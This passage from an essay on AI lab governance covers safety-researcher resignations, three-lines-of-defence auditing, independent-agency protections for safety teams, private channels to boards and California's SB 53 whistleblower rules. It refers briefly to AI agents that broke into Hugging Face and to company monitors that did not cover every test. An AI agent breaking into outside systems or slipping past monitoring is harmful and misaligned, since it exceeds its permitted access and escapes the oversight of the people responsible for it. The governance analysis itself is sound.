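An employee who has given up on being heard can resign and speak in public. Jan Leike did so in May 2024, complaining among other things that the superalignment team lacked computing power. Carroll Wainwright, a colleague quoted by Fortune (2024), wrote that nobody had pushed harder for safety, so by his account OpenAI lost its most persistent internal critic.

Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left that April and later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. At the time, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

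Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months at the company and two months before any of Coxon's shares would have vested. Coxon's announcement, which drew more than 115 million views, warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon reported seeing no compromises on safety at Anthropic but feared that competition would force it to cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

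Coxon exposed no concealed wrongdoing, although Axios used the word whistleblower. Leike's complaint was more specific, and the three researchers at OpenAI had not chosen to leave. Hubinger's reply may be the most encouraging part of the story, because Hubinger, a senior employee, publicly endorsed a frightening criticism. But Hubinger was confirming a general worry, and an employee who revealed a particular failed test would take a greater risk.

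Giving up the shares made Coxon more believable, although Coxon still owned some in OpenAI, a former employer. But outsiders usually learn more from a resignation about the person's beliefs than about any one model, because former employees must still keep company secrets. Resignations also leave a staff that agrees with management a little more than before.

### Three lines and an auditor

Banks and other large companies often divide risk control among three "lines". The first is the people who build and run things, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is the risk managers, who set limits and challenge the first line. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether everyone else is doing their job properly. The auditors report to the board's audit committee, though the chief executive may still handle their budget and daily administration.

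At OpenAI, the researchers who train models would be the first line. The second would include the teams that test those models and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has not announced a third line for model safety, which would be a team of employees who audit the first two lines and answer to the safety committee.

Such an auditor would only have needed to ask in June whether the company's monitors covered every test, find that they did not, and tell the committee. That would not have required understanding the agents that broke into Hugging Face better than their builders did.

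Separate reporting weakens the incentives that insiders share, because an auditor's promotion no longer depends on the people who want a launch. It also gives directors evidence that management hasn't filtered. But it doesn't remove shared assumptions, because auditors mostly compare what people did with what the rules require. Vaughan found that the NASA managers who launched Challenger had followed the rules.

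The lines also have to be separate in practice. NASA's safety staff resembled a second line, but the programmes they checked paid for most of their work. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the three lines had created a false sense of security. Responsibilities were blurred, and risk managers and auditors lacked the standing to challenge the bankers who brought in the money. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake by making someone junior its safety auditor.

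### Safety teams as independent agencies

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Caputo (2024) proposes protecting safety teams the way American law has protected the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president cannot remove them without cause. The Fed funds itself with interest on government securities, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money.

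Caputo mainly objected that OpenAI's chief executive controlled the groups meant to tell the board about the company's risks. If the team testing a model found a danger, the Safety Advisory Group could disagree and recommend doing nothing. OpenAI has since rewritten its rules, but management still controls the appointments.

Under the proposal, the board would approve appointments to the advisory group and the testing team, and members would be protected from removal. Their pay would come from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth, and they would report directly to the board. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and use money that could go to other work. It would also make a poor safety researcher harder to replace.

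These protections reduce the fear of speaking and the financial incentive to approve a launch. The fund would have to replace shares as well as salaries, because an employee who must stay six months to earn shares has a reason to stay quiet until then. But the members would still come from the same field and probably still believe that their company should build frontier models. If the board merely approved management's candidates, management would also keep much of its control over who got the job.

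Protection from removal wouldn't by itself have saved the three researchers' jobs, since mishandling secrets would be a valid cause for dismissal under almost any rule. The key issue is who decides whether it happened. OpenAI could have suspended their access at once to protect its secrets and kept paying them while the safety committee heard both sides. The committee would then have known whether the researchers mishandled secrets, which the public still doesn't know.

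### A private line to outside directors

Employees can also go straight to directors, as Ilya Sutskever did with the memo that helped bring about Altman's dismissal in 2023. After a major security incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo with the board about the company's weak protection against spies. Aschenbrenner says that the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, reportedly for leaking information, and denied that his security concerns were the reason.

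If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, being able to email the directors was not enough. The safety committee would need to meet staff regularly without executives present, and to choose whom it meets. It could interview everyone who leaves a safety team, since departing staff have less to fear and can often tell the committee more. Management could be required to get the committee's consent before disciplining anyone who had recently raised a concern with it. Someone would eventually abuse that rule by filing a complaint just before a deserved dismissal, but the committee could check the dates and judge for itself.

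A private line from employees to the board removes management's control over what directors hear. In the model by Adams and Ferreira, a strict board hears little from a wary chief executive, and a private line would give that board another source. It does less to change incentives, because a researcher with valuable shares may not want to delay a launch even in secret. And if everyone at the company considers a test result harmless, nobody will report it. Part-time directors would also receive false alarms and complaints motivated by grudges, and they would need their own staff to sort through them.

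### What California's law protects

Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Whether the three researchers legally count as whistleblowers depends partly on whom they told. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan, said that California generally protects employees who report to the government or inside their company. It doesn't protect those who tell a private organisation or the press, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't.

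Senate Bill 53, the state's law on frontier models, follows this pattern. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe or a breach of the law. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a superior or colleague with power to investigate. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

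Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers internally, and must pass the reports to their directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. The law thus requires a channel from staff to outside directors that many companies would not have built by themselves. But a quarter is a long time in this industry, and a report of OpenAI's first warning about its agents could have met the deadline and still reached the directors after the break-in.

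The law reduces employees' fear of speaking up and gives directors some evidence that management has not chosen. It does not change employees' shareholdings or beliefs. Its threshold is also high. A researcher who merely thinks that a test was too easy, or that a monitor has a gap, may struggle to show a specific danger of catastrophe, but these small doubts are the ones a safety board most needs to hear early.

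Bullock's caution about private organisations is reasonable, because an employee could otherwise hand trade secrets to any group that called itself a safety organisation. A legislature could still protect disclosures to evaluators whom the company has already invited in and who have agreed to keep its secrets. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in, so such a rule would have covered at least some of what Korbak told METR. The rule would also help evaluators like Apollo Research, whose contact with employees OpenAI limits.

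### Protected insiders in place of outsiders

If a company adopted all of these measures, its safety staff would have secure jobs, their own auditors, a private channel to the board, and better evidence than any outsider. In many cases that would be enough. Before the Hugging Face break-in, and again when AI began speeding up Anthropic's research, someone inside had the important fact. The difficulty was getting it to people who would act on it or publish it.

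Protecting insiders who speak up helps less when none of them sees a danger. The three dismissed researchers criticised OpenAI about as openly as employees can, yet they were proud of their work there, and its research leader agreed with their recommendations. Their letter is about how to reach superintelligence safely, not whether OpenAI should be trying to. Someone who thinks it shouldn't would interpret the same test results differently, but is unlikely to have taken a job there.

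Insiders disagree more than this suggests. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development, and the petition took the word "pacing" from Wang. Hiring outsiders also adds less variety than one might expect. Two of the dismissed insiders came from organisations that now test OpenAI's models. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

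Even with ideal protection, employees would still have a duty to keep their company's information confidential. The public learned of Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up only because METR could read it and publish its findings.
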